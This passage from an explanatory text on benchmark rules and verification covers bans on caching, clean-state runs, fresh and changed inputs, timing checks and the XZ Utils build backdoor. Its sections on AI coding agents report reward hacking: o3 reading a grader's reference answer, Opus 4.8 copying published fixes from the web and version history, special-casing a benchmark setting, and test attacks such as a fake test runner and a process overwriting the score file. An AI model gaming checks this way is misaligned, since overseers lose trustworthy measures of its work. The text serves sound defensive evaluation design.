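Other organisations keep both kinds of measurement, much as the TPC did in 1999. SemiAnalysis' *Prefix caching* explains that the company's InferenceX benchmark turns prefix caching off for tests on random text, so that the results can serve as a baseline without reuse. The companion benchmark, AgentX, leaves caching on and publishes the *hit rate*, the share of reusable work that the cache supplied, next to each result. The baseline remains useful because, as SemiAnalysis' *A Brief Overview of Agentic Workloads* argues,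 it largely reflects the speed of the chip and its basic software.

### Answers built in before the run

A ban on caching doesn't cover everything a program can contain when it starts. In January 2024 the software engineer Gunnar Morling ran the One Billion Row Challenge, a contest to write the fastest Java program that could read a file with a billion temperature measurements and print the minimum, mean and maximum for each weather station.

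Some Java tools can run part of a program while building it and save the results in the finished file. A contestant could have read the measurements at that stage and delivered a program that only printed the answers. Morling's rules prohibited this by requiring the program to do the computation when it runs. They also required a program to work for any valid station names, so nobody could rely on the names in the test file.

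Advance knowledge can also make a program faster even if the program stores no answers. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) publishes a widely used set of processor benchmarks. Vendors choose the compiler that translates these programs into machine code, and a good compiler makes the code faster. SPEC wants compiler improvements to help a wider class of programs than its own benchmarks.

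In early 2024 SPEC attached a notice to more than 2,600 published results for Intel processors. SPEC had ruled that Intel's compiler made a change with narrow applicability, based on prior knowledge of one benchmark's code and data. The benchmark converts documents from one format to another. SPEC stopped publishing results that used the change but left the old ones in its database for reference.

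The Intel-compiled program converted the documents from the source inputs on every run, so it would have satisfied a rule that only required computation from source inputs. But the claim that its score would carry over to other software was wrong, and a rule-maker who cares about that needs a separate clause.

### What the rule has to settle

The first choice is what counts as a source input. A program that processes orders may need exchange rates as well as the order file, because some orders are in Swiss francs. The rule should name each file and fix its version, for example with a published hash.

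Deciding which derived data a program may bring along is harder. The 2019 MLPerf draft forbids encoding any information about the input data set "in any form". But submitters often round a model's weights to shorter numbers to save time, and they need typical data to choose the rounding well. MLPerf supplies a small set of examples for this purpose.

A submitter might hide a complete set of new weights in the rounding procedure and use them to replace the old ones. MLPerf prevents this by requiring the description of the procedure to be "much much smaller" than the weights it produces. This requirement is easy to check, because a reviewer only has to compare two file sizes.

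Version 6.0 of MLPerf Inference is a newer example (MLCommons, 2026). For one workload, it allows speculative decoding, in which a small helper model guesses the next few tokens and the full model checks them together. A helper trained on the benchmark's own questions could guess unusually well, so submitters must use the official helper with fixed settings and may not train it further.

When the clock starts determines whether preparation counts towards the score. A Microsoft manager quoted by ESJ said the drawback of materialized views is that they move work from the report to the other transactions in the database. Timing only the report leaves that work out. If preparation is too varied to include in the score, the organisers can still time it and publish the result separately.

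Reuse within a run and reuse between runs need separate decisions. A program that adds up a customer's orders twice in one minute may reasonably keep the first total if the aim is a realistic service, but not if the aim is to measure how fast it adds. Reuse between runs is easier to miss because software may do it by default. LatticeFlow's *Caching* describes a tool for evaluating AI models that reuses earlier results unless the user chooses another policy. Each evaluation has to declare its policy in a settings file, though, so a rule could require a particular setting there.

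Disclosure should include figures that a reader can calculate with, such as a cache hit rate, because "We used caching" is of little use. *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (Gaikwad, 2026), a draft for an internet standard, lists several such measures, including the prefix-cache hit rate and how much sooner the first token arrives because of the cache. Organisers can also withhold the test tasks. Artificial Analysis lets systems in its agent benchmark reuse prefixes, but it keeps the test set private and gives entrants only a representative sample for tuning. A system can therefore benefit from repetition during the test without having prepared for the particular tasks.

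Finally, the rule should state what happens after a breach. In MLPerf's first round, reviewers raised problems with the submitters, who had to fix them and submit again, and 595 of more than 600 results passed. *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022) lets auditors examine anything suspicious, even if it isn't on their list. The organisers can remove a score without proving intent, but they need evidence of intent to punish someone.

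### A vague rule made precise

Suppose the shop owner now invites several programmers to compete for her business. She will send each program a long series of customer numbers and time the replies. She wants to know how fast each program adds up orders, and her first attempt at a rule is this:

> Totals must be computed from the order file. No cheating with stored results.

One bidder sorts the order file by customer the night before, so that the program can find each customer's orders quickly. Is the sorted file a stored result? Another bidder adds a column with a running total across the whole sorted file. The running total is 195 euros after the last order of customer 17 and 505 after the last order of customer 42, the next customer in the file. The program subtracts 195 from 505 to get customer 42's total of 310 euros. It has stored no customer's total and computes the answer from numbers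 in a file derived from the orders, but it doesn't add up customer 42's orders during the timed run.

The owner could argue with each bidder about what she meant by cheating. She would do better to write down the purpose, that the times should show how fast a program adds up orders, and then these clauses:

1. The source inputs are the file `orders.csv`, which the owner's script supplies at the start of each run, and the customer numbers that the script sends. The program may use no other data about orders or customers.
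2. Before the first customer number arrives, the program may convert, sort or index the orders. It may not store any value calculated from the amounts of two or more orders.
3. The script times preparation and replies separately, and the owner publishes both times. The time for a reply runs from the moment the script sends a customer number until it receives the total.
4. The program must add up the orders again for every request, even for a repeated customer number. It may keep nothing from one run to the next except its code, and the code may contain no data from an order file.
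5. The bidder hands over the source code, with a list of every file that the program reads or writes and every value that it keeps between requests.
6. If a program breaks clauses 1 to 4 and the bidder has declared it, the owner lists its times in a separate table headed "with stored totals". If the bidder has not declared it, she publishes no times for that program until the bidder has corrected it and she has run it again.

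These clauses settle most of the arguments in advance:

| What the program does | Main table? | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts the orders by customer before the first request | Yes | 2 |
| Stores a running total beside each order | No | 2 |
| Keeps last month's totals and adds this month's orders | No | 2 and 4 |
| Returns the first total again when a customer number repeats | No | 4 |
| Includes totals that the bidder calculated while building the program | No | 4 |

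The boundary in clause 2 isn't perfect. If a customer has placed only one order, the sorted file already contains that customer's total, and the program just reads it. The owner can accept this because the order file she supplied contains the total too. The clause also forbids a harmless way to save space, which is to store the difference between each amount and the one before, because that difference is calculated from two orders. If a bidder asks to do this, the owner can add it to a list of exceptions, as MLPerf did with its approved preparation steps.

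The rule should state its purpose, because no list of clauses will anticipate every trick. The 2019 MLPerf draft requires results to conform to the "letter and spirit" of its rules. A stated purpose gives the owner a basis for rejecting a new trick. The numbered clauses protect bidders if she reinterprets that purpose after seeing the results.

If a bidder uses an AI agent to write the program, the owner's script has to enforce as many of the rule's clauses as it can, for example by supplying a new order file for each run. Putting the rule in the agent's instructions is not enough, because such instructions did little to change o3's behaviour.

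### The objection that caching is good engineering

An engineer might object that the rule penalizes the best program, because no real shop would add up the same orders a thousand times a day. A benchmark that requires this would give higher scores to machines that do pointless work quickly.

The history of TPC-D supports this objection. Nambiar and Poess credit the benchmark with spurring the development of the structures that undermined it, because those structures raised scores so much. Customers then got faster databases. If the TPC had banned stored answers in the first version, vendors would have had less reason to build them. Nambiar and Poess also point out that real data warehouses contain summary tables, even though TPC-H forbids them.

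But a cache's benefit depends on the requests as well as the engineering. If a fresh answer takes time *T*, a cached one takes time *c*, and the hit rate is *h*, the average time is

$$(1-h)\,T + h\,c.$$

Suppose one system takes 100 milliseconds to compute a fresh answer and 1 millisecond to return a cached one, while another has no cache and always takes 50 milliseconds. If 80% of the requests in a benchmark hit the cache, the first system averages about 21 milliseconds and wins. For a buyer whose customers rarely repeat a request, the hit rate might be 10%. The first system would then average about 90 milliseconds, which is slower than the second.

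Small differences in hit rate matter most when the rate is already high. SemiAnalysis reports rates above 95% for agent workloads. A rise from 95% to 97.5% halves the remaining computation, so it can matter as much as a chip that is twice as fast. Whether a buyer would get the same rate depends on how much memory the system has, how long it keeps old data and how it distributes requests among machines.

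This is a good reason to publish the hit rate, but only sometimes a reason for a ban. A ban makes sense when the organisers want to compare the underlying computation, or when the benchmark repeats requests so often that it produces a hit rate no buyer will get in practice. If the requests come from realistic work, a separate table that includes the hit rate preserves the comparison without discouraging a useful technique.

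The shop owner needs the rule while she compares the bidders, because without it the fastest program might be fastest only because it had already processed the same orders. Once she has hired a bidder, she can ask for stored totals that change with every new order.

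## Running a computation from a clean state

The shop owner's rule lets a program keep only its code from one run to the next. She can enforce most of this by starting each program on a machine it has never used, with only the code and the order file. This is a *clean-state run*, a run that starts with only the code and the source inputs, with all earlier results removed. If the program still returns the right totals, it can't have loaded them from a file it saved during an earlier run.

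If the program may be looking for shortcuts, deleting a few files is not enough. The full procedure has nine steps:

1. List everything the program will be able to read.
2. Record hashes of the code and the source inputs.
3. Delete compiled files, saved outputs, caches and version history.
4. Rebuild the program from its source code.
5. Run it before the reference answer exists, or where it can't read the answer.
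6. Block the network, except for addresses the task needs.
7. Stop every process that the program leaves behind.
8. Log which files the program opens.
9. Grade the output in a separate place.

The network block and the log have to be in place before the program starts. The main drawback is that the computer has to repeat the whole computation, so auditors of very long computations may check saved intermediate results instead.

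*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes a benchmark for AI coding agents that follows most of this procedure. It has 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 assignments in which the agent keeps extending its own code. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua and then upgrades it, version by version, to 5.5. After each assignment, a *verifier*, a program that does the checker's job, builds and tests the code. By then the agent has had two to four hours to put anything in its folder. Zeng, Liu and Lin therefore assume the code may be hostile, and they attacked their own early verifiers to find weaknesses.

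### Preparing the files

The list of what the program can read has to cover installed programs, settings and memory as well as the program's own folder. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an agent that had to repair a 2019 fault in jq, a tool for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the fault with the machine's installed copy of jq, but that copy was newer than the repair and worked correctly. The agent concluded that a repair already existed and searched for it. Making the list takes time, and the person making it will probably miss something.

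*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) describes a benchmark where an agent trains a small model and can change the scoring script. The benchmark hashes the script to catch later edits, and its stricter set-ups compute the score with an untouched copy outside the agent's folder. Hashing takes little compute, but the shop owner needs a new hash whenever a real order changes the file.

Agents have found answers in caches and version histories, and deleting earlier results removes them. Before the agent starts, Cursor replaces a project's history with a new one that contains only the current version. It restores the original history for the tests. In Multi-step SWE's speed tasks, the designers also removed the fast versions of the functions that the agent must speed up, including versions for other kinds of processor, which the agent could have adapted. Deleting the history makes a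 task less like real work, because programmers have legitimate reasons to read it, such as finding out why somebody wrote a line.

Rebuilding from source prevents a program from passing with a compiled file that doesn't match its code. Multi-step SWE's verifier ignores any compiled program the agent leaves behind and compiles its own from the source. Rebuilding takes time, and a legitimate program can fail if it depends on a file that the rebuild leaves out.

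One of the designers' test attacks still worked after the rebuild. The task was to write a compiler for Protocol Buffers, a format for exchanging data. The submission consisted of a small C program and a compressed file that hid the official compiler. The build unpacked the official compiler, and the C program only ran it. The verifier now searches every file the agent can write, including compressed ones, for code from the original project.

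### Keeping the answer out of reach

If the grader runs the submitted code before computing the reference answer, the code can't find that answer and return it. o3 spent its run doing exactly this when METR caught it, because the grader had computed its answer first. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack on a KernelBench task, in which the submitted kernel read the reference answers from saved files. Running the kernel first prevented this, but the kernel could then alter the reference program before it ran, so that program had to be moved to a protected place.

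Often the answers have to exist in advance because they come with an official set of tests. The program must then run under a user account that can't read them. In Multi-step SWE's task of writing tools for the Go language, a test attack read the expected-output files and passed 62 of 133 cases. The verifier now runs submitted code without administrator rights, and only an administrator can read those files. A program that legitimately needs administrator rights won't run in this setup.

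A process that continues after the run ends can change the result. In another test attack, a background process overwrote the score file with a 1, and the assignment passed. The verifier now stops all the agent's processes before it computes the score. If a legitimate program needs a background service, such as a database, the verifier has to restart it.

A log of opened files can catch what the other steps miss. Atinafu and Cohen's system logs which script opened each file and whether the file held training or test data, and it can also refuse access. In scripted attacks, protecting only the scoring script or only the test data left the other open, while protecting both stopped every attack. Using both protections made the median run about 2% longer when the agent changed nothing. When agents edited the code themselves, protecting the scoring made runs 25 to 31% longer, partly because those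 agents triggered more evaluations.

### Cutting off the published answer

Cursor used an AI auditor to examine 731 runs in which Anthropic's Opus 4.8 tried to fix bugs from SWE-Bench Pro. The auditor saw the task and everything Opus did, but not whether the fix passed. In 57% of the runs, Opus found the published fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the version history for the later commit that contained the fix.

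Jain reports that scores fell when Cursor removed the history and blocked all network access except to software package registries. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Opus 4.8 lost 9.1 points and Composer 2.5 lost 7.5.

These losses are smaller than one might expect from the audit. Opus 4.8 had retrieved the published repair in 63% of its successful runs, or about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points. It could apparently solve roughly three quarters of those tasks without the repair. The open score was still useless as a measure of its skill, because it also counted copied repairs.

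The fall is only a rough measure of the effect of copying, because blocking the web also deprives honest agents of documentation. Jain adds that the size of the gap depends on the instructions, and that agents tried to cheat more often when Cursor told them to work without stopping. The history leak happened because Cursor was using old copies of the benchmark's software, from before its maintainers removed the later history.

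An agent blocked from one website can look for the repair on another. After Poolside removed the version history from its tasks, Adams and colleagues saw agents look for repairs on GitHub, where many of the projects are public, and then in package registries and web archives. One agent tried to download another release of the library it was repairing. Cursor's set-up has this weakness, since a registry that supplies the packages a task needs may also supply a later release that contains the repair. A checker can prevent this by storing the exact package versions the task needs and blocking the registry as well.

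A complete block would also prevent legitimate uses of the internet. Poolside found that its set-up and grading programs needed GitHub to install software, and that honest agents used it to read the code of other libraries. One task in another benchmark requires a video from YouTube. In 56 of its 69 tasks, Multi-step SWE has the necessary tools already installed and blocks everything except the connection to the AI model. The other 13, which involve moving old software to newer frameworks, give agents open access to the web.

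### Grading in a separate place

The final step is to copy the output to a separate *container*, an isolated software environment with its own files, and grade it there. If a program has tampered with the test tools on its own machine, that doesn't affect the grade unless the copied files include the tampered tools. In a test attack on one of Multi-step SWE's Java tasks, the agent's folder contained a fake version of the standard test runner, which reported every test as passed. The verifier now loads its own test runner first.

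Zeng, Zhong and colleagues looked for such gaps in 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks for command-line agents. They told three AI models to pass the tasks without doing the work, and at least one model succeeded on 409 tasks (22%). People can't repair that many verifiers by hand, so the researchers had weaker AI models do it.

The method first moves the grading into a separate container and restricts which files are copied there. One agent, the hacker, then reads the verifier's code and tries to pass by cheating. If it succeeds, another agent, the fixer, changes the verifier, the agent's environment or the list of copied files. A review must find that the change doesn't weaken the checks, all known honest solutions must still pass, and a fresh agent must be able to solve the task honestly. The cycle repeats up to 15 times.

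The repairs came from GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, and three stronger models then attacked the repaired verifiers. For Claude Opus 5, on 102 tasks from the benchmark Terminal Bench, these shares of attempts succeeded:

| Type of attempt | Original verifier | After separation | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attack without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
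| Attack with a list of known tricks | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack with the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Separation defeated most of the known tricks but hardly hindered an attacker that could read the verifier's code. Even after the repairs, such an attacker beat 72% of the tasks at least once in three attempts. The difference was larger on KernelBench, where the repairs stopped all of Opus 5's attacks when it had no hints, but 81% of its attacks still succeeded when it had the verifier's code. Hiding the verifier's code from the agent is therefore worthwhile, but a benchmark that relies on secrecy will fail if the code leaks.

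A verifier that rejected everything would stop every attack, so a repaired verifier must also accept honest solutions, and most still passed. On Terminal Bench, the honest success rates of all three stronger models stayed within about two points of their original values. On SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks, they fell by 4 to 8 points. Some of that loss may come from repairs that reject honest work. When the researchers left out the three checks on each repair, Opus 5's honest success rate on Terminal Bench dropped to 71%, although its attacks also succeeded slightly less often.

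Testing a repaired verifier with a new honest solution can reveal a fault that the known solutions miss. In one task, which was to write a program that classifies images, the repaired verifier accepted all 11 known solutions, but a new honest solution failed because it used a file that the verifier no longer copied. The fixer added that file to the list of files to copy.

The recorded model charges were about $1.45 per task on Terminal Bench and $4.42 on KernelBench, excluding some review calls. That is cheap compared with an expert's time. However, the researchers kept only tasks that had passed an initial check by the weaker model, so the method is less tested on tasks that the weaker model can't solve. The attacking models are also older than those Zeng, Liu and Lin tested on Multi-step SWE, and newer ones may find more gaps.

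### Building software from source

Compiling software is also a computation from source inputs, since it turns source code into a finished program. Most people download the finished program and trust that it came from the published source.

In 2024 that trust failed for XZ Utils, a set of compression tools used on many Linux systems. A developer called Jia Tan, probably a pseudonym, spent more than two years earning the maintainer's confidence, then planted a backdoor that let an attacker run commands on affected servers without logging in. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs how it worked. In February 2024, Jia Tan added two test files containing the hidden backdoor to the project's public repository. Compression tools need test files, some of them damaged on purpose, so unreadable data attracted no attention there. The commands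 to extract the backdoor were in an altered build script, which Jia Tan kept out of the repository and included only in release archives uploaded by hand.

Many Linux distributions, which package Linux and its programs for users, compiled XZ Utils from those archives, so anyone who reviewed the public repository was reading different code. Freund (2024), the engineer who discovered the backdoor, noted that building from the repository would not insert it.

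Starting from a clean machine would not have helped a distribution that used the archive, because the malicious instructions were in its source input. Checking a hash would not have helped either. The distribution NixOS had chosen the malicious archive and recorded its hash, so the hash matched. A rule for building software has to specify where the source comes from, in this case the public repository.

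Following such a rule is difficult. Lins and colleagues examined about 61 packages that popular server software on Debian, another distribution, depends on. Only 10 used the archive that the hosting site generates automatically from the repository. Developers often add ready-made build scripts to their own archives, so an archive may differ from the repository for good reasons. Malka (2025) explains in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* that NixOS needed the ready-made scripts because the tool that generates them depends on XZ Utils.

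A file log would also have exposed the attack, since compiling a program should not require its test files. Pappas and Gazzillo's *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) introduces Foreman, a small tool that checks which files each phase of a build has opened. On the compromised version of XZ Utils, it flagged exactly the two malicious test files. But someone has to specify which files each phase may open, and also barring the earlier configuration phase from the test files would have caused dozens of false alarms. Foreman relies on the last access time Linux records for each file, which many systems don't update on every read, so a serious check needs a fuller log.

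A build is *reproducible* if independent parties can compile the same source and get bit-for-bit identical files. A user can then check that a downloaded program matches its source without trusting whoever compiled it. A file that passes this check could still be a copy of somebody else's build. This hardly matters to the user, who wants to know what the program contains, but it would matter to a benchmark that paid people to compile.

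Malka used this property to test XZ Utils. He compiled it once from the uploaded archive and once from the repository, and compared the resulting libraries. With the backdoor active, the library from the archive was 48 kilobytes larger and contained functions that the other lacked. But Malka had to change a setting to activate the backdoor, because Jia Tan had designed it for other distributions. Without that change the two libraries were identical, so the comparison would not have revealed the backdoor on NixOS. The comparison also fails if a corrupted compiler inserts the same backdoor into both builds.

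Reproducibility takes continuing work. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) rebuilt 709,816 packages from the collection that NixOS uses. More than 99% still compiled, and between 69% and 91% were bit-for-bit identical, depending on the date of the collection. About 15% of the mismatches occurred because the build wrote the current date into the file.

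Old builds are harder to repeat when their dependencies, the other software they need, are no longer available. Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that had once been reproducible. Of these, 83% still compiled, and 94% of those (about 78% of the total) matched the original exactly. Missing dependencies caused 76% of the failed builds. Anyone who may have to repeat a run years later should store the dependencies with the source inputs.

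Debian made reproducibility a requirement in May 2026. In *bits from the release team*, Gevers (2026) announced that new packages that can't be reproduced would no longer enter the version of Debian being prepared for release. The same applies to packages that were reproducible and no longer are. In a follow-up message, Gevers invited maintainers to ask for exceptions.

### Answers in the code or the model

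The shop owner's second programmer can pass all nine steps. His five totals are part of the source code, so the owner hashes them, rebuilds the program with them and runs it on an empty machine. The program still returns the stored totals. An agent in Cursor's study did something similar when it obtained the hidden tests and hard-coded the error message needed to pass them. Deleting the tests or rebuilding the program afterwards would not have removed the answer.

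An AI model also retains what it learned in training. If its training data included the published repair, it may be able to write the repair from memory, without network access or version history. The log would show an agent writing code, just as it would if the agent had worked out the repair.

Zeng, Liu and Lin looked for signs of this in their task on simdutf, a library that converts text between formats. The agents had to write fast versions of functions whose original fast versions are public. Across 252 assignments, a median of 9% of an agent's added lines matched a line anywhere in the original project, and the highest share was 21%. Many ordinary lines match by chance. Counting only matches with the corresponding original file, the researchers found a median of 0.2% and a high of 5.7%.

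These figures make large-scale copying unlikely for this library, but the count would miss a copy with renamed variables. For PHP and Ruby, the verifier also compares code structure, which can catch renamed copies. Neither method detects a model that has memorized the idea behind a solution and implements it differently, though it is debatable whether that is copying. Tasks from private code reduce the risk, since a model is less likely to have had access to the solution. Cursor also prefers them because they let agents keep their normal tools.

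The shop owner can catch the stored totals more simply by adding a customer's order to the file before the clean run and checking whether that customer's total changes.

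## Testing with fresh inputs, changed inputs and timing

The added order exposes the stored totals because the second programmer could not have known about it when he wrote his table. It is a *fresh challenge*, an input that the checker chooses unpredictably after the other party has finalized its program or data. The owner's first five customers were not fresh challenges, so she should wait until he has delivered the program and then pick customers at random.

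### How many fresh inputs are enough

Suppose a program has stored answers for a share *c* of all possible inputs and fails on the rest. It passes one random test with probability *c*, and it passes *k* independent tests with probability

$$c^k.$$

A table that covers 90% of the customers passes five random tests 59% of the time. The owner needs 44 tests to bring that down to about 1%. The number rises quickly as the table gets closer to complete:

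| Share of inputs stored | Tests needed to cut the chance of passing to 1% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7 |
| 90% | 44 |
| 99% | 459 |
| 99.9% | 4,603 |

The 1% is the chance that a program with such a table passes the tests. The chance that a program which passed contains such a table also depends on how common these programs are. No number of tests will expose a complete table like Block's.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent. If a shop has only 100 customers, testing 44 different ones is slightly better than the formula implies, and a table covering 90 of the 100 would pass only 0.2% of the time. More often, dependence weakens the test. If the table covers everyone who joined before June and the owner draws her 44 customers from last year's list, every test will pass, and she will learn no more from 44 tests than from one.

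Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, found a similar weakness in KernelBench. One of its tasks applies the softmax function to each row of a matrix with 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns. The numbers in the matrix are random, but its shape never changes. Each row of outputs adds up to 1, so a typical output is about 0.0000025. The benchmark allows errors of 0.0001, so even a block of zeros would be within tolerance. KernelBench accepted a kernel that left half of the outputs unwritten, and another that stored every value one place too far to the right.

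On a smaller matrix, the correct outputs are larger, and both kernels' errors were then more than six times the tolerance. Testing with more random numbers of the same kind would not have exposed the kernels.

### Speed-ups that vanished on a new configuration

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) measured how often AI-written kernels depend on the particular cases used to score them. Gallego gave 22 tasks from scientific computing and cryptography to Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. In each round, a model wrote a kernel and received its speed and accuracy scores on about three configurations, such as different problem sizes. The new kernel replaced the old one only if it scored higher. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the final kernel on a configuration held out from the search.

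In 53 cases, the final kernel was at least 5% faster than the starting kernel on the familiar configurations. In 16 of those (30%), the gain did not carry over to the held-out configuration. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 44%.

One task included a setting, *d*, that was 2 in all the familiar configurations. Opus wrote a fast path for *d* = 2, which it called "the benchmark case", and this made its kernel eight times faster. On the held-out configuration, where *d* was 3, the kernel was 10% slower than the one Opus had started from. The instructions forbade hard-coding such values, but Opus technically complied, because its kernel read *d* at run time and then checked whether it was 2.

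Like Intel's compiler change, these kernels stored no answers but made a speed-up look more general than it was. The special case, like the shop program's table, covers the inputs the checker is known to use, so the same kind of test exposes it.

Gallego had an AI auditor trace the cause of each failure and then reviewed its verdicts. Nine kernels favoured the familiar configurations, as Opus's did. Two gave wrong results in code that the search had never run. Three used strategies that suited the familiar sizes or data, and the other two were not tailored to the benchmark. In one of these two cases, both the old and the new kernel already ran at 97% of the hardware's limit on the held-out configuration, so there was no room for a speed-up. The 30% is therefore a rate of failed speed-ups, not of cheating. Nobody had told the models to game the benchmark; keeping whichever kernel scored higher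 was enough to produce the special cases.

Kernels can do much worse on new inputs. In *Metal-Sci* (2026), Gallego's earlier description of the scientific tasks, a kernel that appeared about three times faster was four times slower on the held-out size. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) examined 2,638 AI-written kernels that had already been accepted as correct. Of those it could test, 23.6% failed on more varied input values and 18.1% failed on a new shape.

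### Choosing inputs that a program cannot anticipate

A held-out input is useless if the program's author can guess it. Three of Gallego's task descriptions included the held-out configuration by mistake, and four kernels contained a special branch for it. When he removed the information and ran the search again, one GPT-5.5 kernel fell from 2.3 to 0.68 times the original speed on that configuration. Most of the other kernels still did well, so the leak had inflated few of the results.

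Keeping the test input secret isn't enough when there are only a few plausible choices. Published cryptographic standards use a handful of prime numbers, and a model can write a branch for each. The checker has far more input sizes to choose from. If a program has special cases for *L* values, and no value has a probability above *p* of being drawn, the chance of drawing one of them is at most *Lp*. With ten special cases and 100,000 equally likely sizes, that is 1 in 10,000. Two of Gallego's tests worked because they used sizes such as 192 and 1,536, while the models had written special cases for powers of two.

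A checker should vary the distribution of the values as well as the size of the problem, because unusual sizes don't expose a program that depends on that distribution. In one task, Gemini's kernel was almost seven times faster on the familiar data, which spread work evenly over many memory locations. On data that sent much of the work to a few locations, it was only 2% faster.

Fresh inputs also go stale when programmers learn the results and revise their programs. Suppose a checker reuses *N* randomly drawn configurations and reveals *b* bits of information about the scores along the way. Gallego proves that, except with probability β, the final program's true average score is at most

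$$r = R\sqrt{\frac{(b+1)\ln 2+\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

below its measured score, where *R* is the range of possible scores. If ten rounds each reveal only whether the new program beat the old one, guaranteeing the score to within a tenth of the range with 95% confidence takes about 530 configurations. A program fixed beforehand would need about 150. Gallego's search used three and returned detailed speeds, which would raise the requirement to about 67,000. It is much cheaper to hold one configuration back until the end.

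### Changing an input

A checker can also change a source input from an earlier run and work out how the output must change. If the owner raises one of customer 42's orders by 17.43 euros, that customer's total must rise by the same amount. If she deletes the order, the total must fall by the order's amount. If she shuffles the lines of the file or changes one of customer 17's orders, customer 42's total must stay the same. She doesn't need to know the correct total for any of these checks, so the method is useful for computations too long to repeat by hand.

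The choice of change matters because some changes won't reveal the use of stored results. A program that keeps last month's totals and adds this month's orders will respond correctly to a new order, even if the owner's rule forbids using stored totals. It will fail if the checker alters an order from last year. The change must also shift the correct result by more than the checker's tolerance. Some changes should have no effect, such as deleting a small order when the program reports only the largest, so the checker must work out the expected response before running the test.

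In an MLPerf audit, the model itself can be the changed input. Jiang suggests asking the company to alter the model slightly, for instance by removing a layer. The company's system should then give bad answers at about the same speed as before. If the answers stay good, they didn't come from the altered model.

Passing a test with a fresh or changed input shows that a program can compute an answer, but not that it computed the answer the checker already has. For example, o3's code would have run a real kernel outside METR's grader. To verify how the existing answer was produced, the checker needs evidence from the original run, and the time it took is often the easiest to get.

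### Comparing times

If a program takes 100 milliseconds on a new input and 1 millisecond when the same input is repeated, it has probably stored the result. The comparison is valid only if the two inputs need the same amount of work. Adding up a customer's orders is faster when there are three than when there are three thousand, even without a cache.

NVIDIA's load-testing tool for language models can insert a unique marker at the start of a prompt. This makes a new input that takes about the same amount of computation as the old one, because the marker adds little length. The beginning of the prompt no longer matches anything in the server's prefix cache, so the server has to process the prompt again. The marker stays the same throughout a recorded session, so the server can still reuse that session's earlier turns. The markers are off by default.

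A repeated run can be faster even when the program recomputes the result, because the processor keeps recently used data in fast memory and many programs do some setup during the first call. Gallego therefore ran each kernel three times before timing it, then timed ten runs and took the median. He repeated the whole measurement three times. A checker who skips the warm-up runs may mistake ordinary start-up time for evidence that later results were loaded from storage.

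The other comparison is with the least time that the work could take. The Stanford lab's calculation for matrix multiplication on an H100 follows a general formula:

$$t_{\min}=\max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{bytes per second}}\right).$$

A program needs at least four seconds to read an 8-gigabyte order file from a disk that delivers 2 gigabytes a second. If a total appears after a tenth of a second, the program did not read the whole file from that disk. It might still have computed the total from the orders, because operating systems often keep recently read files in memory, so the owner should restart the machine and run the program again before drawing conclusions.

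This calculation is only as accurate as the hardware figures used in it. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) describes an AI agent that calculates the limit before it writes a kernel. The agent records the source of every hardware figure it uses, because models otherwise tend to invent peak speeds.

The operation count also depends on the method used. Strassen's 1969 method for multiplying matrices replaces eight multiplications of smaller blocks with seven, so a program that uses it once can take up to an eighth less time than the usual minimum. That saving is too small to explain a run fifty times faster than the minimum.

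A long running time is weak evidence that a program computed its result. Code that does the computation is often slow, but a program that loads a stored answer can also wait before returning it. Nobody would add a delay on a speed benchmark, because it would ruin the score, but someone paid by the hour for computation would have a strong financial incentive to add one.

### How MLPerf looks for stored results

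The first version of MLPerf Inference combined these tests. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* describes four checks, most of them built into LoadGen, the program that sends the queries and measures the time.

To detect caching, LoadGen runs the system once on samples that are all different and once on samples that repeat. If the run with repeats is significantly faster, the system is probably reusing results. Another check measures the speed again after replacing the official random seed, which sets the order of the queries. A system prepared for the official order should slow down.

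Reviewers can also replace the whole data set with their own and compare speed and accuracy with the original results. This can expose a system that stored the answer to every official picture before the run. Such a system would pass the caching check, because it would handle new and repeated pictures equally fast, but it would have no stored answers for the reviewers' pictures.

The fourth check addresses a weakness in the benchmark's design. LoadGen measures speed and accuracy in separate runs, and it normally discards the answers from the speed run to save time. A system could therefore compute its answers less carefully in the speed run than in the accuracy run. To detect this, LoadGen keeps a random selection of answers from a speed run, and a script compares them with the answers from the accuracy run.

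Companies run the required checks themselves and upload the logs. According to MLPerf's *Submission Guidelines*, each run takes at least ten minutes, and the open division, where entrants may change the model, doesn't require these checks.

MLPerf has since narrowed its requirements. In a later list, covering models up to Llama 3.1 405B, it requires the caching check, TEST04, for only three models. Two recognise objects in images or sensor data, and the third generates pictures. This is probably because these models do about the same work on every sample. With text, the work varies with sentence length, so a system that repeatedly receives one short sentence will look fast even without a cache.

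The same list doesn't require the alternate-seed check, TEST05, for any model. The check may be less necessary now because entrants get the seeds late. In the example schedule in MLPerf's submission rules, the organisers hand them out one week before results are due. That leaves little time to prepare for a particular order of queries, but the seeds aren't strictly fresh challenges, since entrants can still change their programs after receiving them.

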